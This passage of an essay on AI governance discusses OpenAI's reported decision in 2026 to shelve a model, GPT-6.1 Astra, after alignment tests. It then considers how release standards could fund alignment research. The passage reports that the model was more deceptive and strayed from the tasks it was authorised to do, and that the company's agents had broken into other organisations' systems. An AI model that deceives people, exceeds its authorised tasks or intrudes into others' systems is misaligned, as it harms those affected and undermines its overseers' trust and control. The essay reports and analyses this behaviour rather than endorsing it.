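In the autumn of 2026 a safety standard did disrupt a company's product plans. OpenAI had intended to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it, and that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, and it launched a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

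Two years after the dispute over the 20% pledge, OpenAI was willing to delay a major product because of an alignment problem. Outsiders don't know how much revenue the delay cost, and a model that strays from its instructions might have sold badly anyway. Still, OpenAI was in a close race with other frontier developers and had good reason to want to release its new model in October.

A standard like this could do more for alignment research than a meeting with officials does. If a model can't be released until it passes, researchers who can find and fix the problem quickly are worth a lot of money to the company, and their budget no longer depends on whether anyone in government values their papers. This works only if managers keep to the standard when it is expensive, and OpenAI set its own standard and could relax it.

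Fear of regulators may have been one reason for the stricter requirements. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the European Commission could fine the company. The White House accord came a day after the news about Astra. These events don't establish why OpenAI made the decision, and Jain explained it by pointing to the test results. If officials did influence the decision, the threat of penalties probably mattered more than the promise of access. The decision also brought OpenAI little visible leniency, since the FTC and the Commission were both looking into the company within a month.
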